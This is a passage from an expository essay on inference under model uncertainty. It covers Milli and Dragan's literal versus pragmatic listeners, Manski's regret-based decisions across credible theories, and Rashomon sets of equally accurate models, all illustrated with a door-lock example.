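Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse: treating an ordinary person as a teacher, or treating a teacher as an ordinary person. Write U(person, listener) for how well the two do together. They prove that

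U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, pragmatic).

Each inequality follows from a definition. The first holds because the pragmatic listener is the best possible response to a teacher. The second holds because a teacher does at least as well with a literal listener as an ordinary person does. The third holds because the literal listener is the best response to an ordinary person. So, on any task, treating an ordinary person as a teacher never does better than treating a teacher as an ordinary person.

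Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles and lost points on some colours. Some people knew that a learner would watch their route to work out which colours were safe. Milli and Dragan had a literal and a pragmatic program infer the safe colours from these routes. The literal program did at least as well even when people were trying to teach, although the difference in that case wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of those who were trying to teach. In simulations with that mixture of people, the pragmatic program's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal program's hardly changed. But this explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pragmatic program would still have been ahead.

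These findings may differ from those of the grid-pattern study because people in that study saw the robot's guess after every symbol and could adapt to it. The 2024 paper by Pu and colleagues supports this explanation. They replayed the symbols that people had placed for each robot in the earlier study to both kinds of listener. With symbols meant for the literal robot, exact pragmatic inference found the pattern in 75% of cases and literal inference in 64%. With symbols meant for the pragmatic robot, the figures were 92% and 15%. The second gap arose partly because people stopped giving examples once the pragmatic robot had succeeded. Still, pragmatic inference seems to help most when people can learn what the listener will infer.

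### Acting without choosing a rule

Manski argues that people who have to make a decision often don't need to pick one rule, as all these methods aim to do. Manski sees no good scientific reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true, and says that those who recommend Occam's razor haven't explained why choosing one theory leads to better decisions. Manski recommends listing every credible theory that fits the data, then choosing an action based on how it would turn out under each one.

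Suppose the lock protects a room full of tools, and the manager knows only that the rule is one of the three conjunctions. The numbers in the table are made up, and higher numbers are better. Relying on the lock is cheap but disastrous if the lock admits anyone without an umbrella, while a guard costs the same whatever the rule is.

| Action | V∧D | D∧¬U | V∧D∧¬U | Worst result | Largest regret |
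| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rely on the lock | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Hire a guard | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Move the best tools elsewhere | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

No action here is *dominated*, meaning at least as bad as another under every rule and worse under some. The manager therefore needs a further criterion:

- **Expected value** weights each result by its probability. If the rules are equally probable, relying on the lock is best, with an average of 6.
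- **Maximin** chooses the action with the best worst result, which is hiring a guard.
- **Minimax regret** compares each result with the best one available under the same rule, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. Moving the best tools never falls short by more than 2.

Moving the tools isn't the best action under any of the three rules, so a manager who first picked one rule, by Occam's razor or any other method, and then did what was best under it would never move them. An advantage of keeping all the hypotheses is that the manager can still choose this action.

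Mixed actions can have the same advantage. Suppose treatment A cures between 50% and 60% of patients, and treatment B between 40% and 90%. Under maximin, everyone gets A. Under minimax regret, Manski's formula assigns B to two-thirds of the patients and A to the rest. This limits the possible loss to about 13 percentage points, compared with 20 if everyone gets B and 40 if everyone gets A.

Manski sees climate policy as a suitable case. Several dozen groups run climate models, and nobody has been able to tell from past data which model is best. Researchers usually combine the models into a single forecast. In 2021 Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio instead compared policies by their largest regret across the models.

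Manski accepts that when no action dominates, we can call a choice reasonable but not optimal. The manager's three criteria lead to three different actions, so the manager still has a choice to make, but it is now about how to treat risk rather than which rule is true.

Deciding what goes on the list is a more serious difficulty. If the manager considers all 1,024 classifiers that fit the log, they split evenly on every unseen visitor. Cutting the list to three conjunctions makes the problem manageable, but this assumes that the rule is a conjunction. Manski says that the list should rest on credible theory and data, and warns that stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions. So this method can replace Occam's razor for picking one hypothesis from the list, but we still need some other reason to leave hypotheses off it.

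### Sets of equally accurate models

Machine-learning researchers study a similar idea, the Rashomon set, which consists of the models that score nearly as well as the best one. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, traces the name to the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 imagined two statisticians fitting different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual tests, but they imply different mechanisms in nature. Computers can now list every good small decision tree for some datasets, so researchers can study the whole set.

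Rudin argues that a large set of equally good models probably contains a simple one. If many models around a complicated curve are equally good, and simpler curves can come close to it, one of those simpler curves is likely to be as good too. This applies mainly to noisy problems, where the data don't determine the answer, and less to problems such as recognising a chair in a photo. When Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires in New York, complicated methods did no better than a simple one. The engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues for letting users choose from the set instead of giving them one model.

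The set can also show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) studies how important a variable is across all the models that fit well. It also warns that averaging the models may not remove the ambiguity, because many averages may fit equally well.

The choice between models that fit equally well may matter a great deal to the people affected. If one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one approves it, the applicant has grounds to object. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses this problem as a "crisis of justifiability". Choosing the highest-scoring model doesn't answer the objection when the differences in score could be due to chance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, among such models, scores on one sample of data were a poor guide to scores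 on another.

Models can also make the same decision for different reasons. V∧D and D∧¬U both open the door at 1100, one because of the card and the other because there is no umbrella. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "decision-basis multiplicity". In medicine, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes equally accurate models that point to different genes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfectly faithful explanation of one model describes one arbitrary member of the set of models that fit.

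Someone could exploit this by reporting whichever accurate model gives the most convenient explanation. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) calls this risk "explanation hackability". It measures the risk by finding the feature that the largest share of the models treat as important, then subtracting that share from 100%. This measure can miss the risk. All three conjunctions for the door mention daytime, so the hackability is zero if we count a fact as important when a rule mentions it. But someone could still choose between a rule that requires a card and one that ignores it.

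### Advice and explanation

Suppose the lock turns away a person with an umbrella and no valid card in daytime (0110). Under V∧D, the reason is the missing card. Under D∧¬U, it is the umbrella. Under V∧D∧¬U, either would have been enough to keep the door shut. Someone who keeps all three rules can list these possible reasons but can't tell the person which one applied.

Manski might not mind, since Manski thinks the point of predicting is to make good decisions. Manski complains that researchers who say their aim is "understanding" rarely explain why it is worth having when it doesn't affect any decision.

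The visitor can get good advice without an explanation, because coming back in daytime with a valid card and no umbrella works under all three rules. But a visitor who takes this advice as a description of how the lock works will believe V∧D∧¬U, and may leave the umbrella at home for years when only the card matters.
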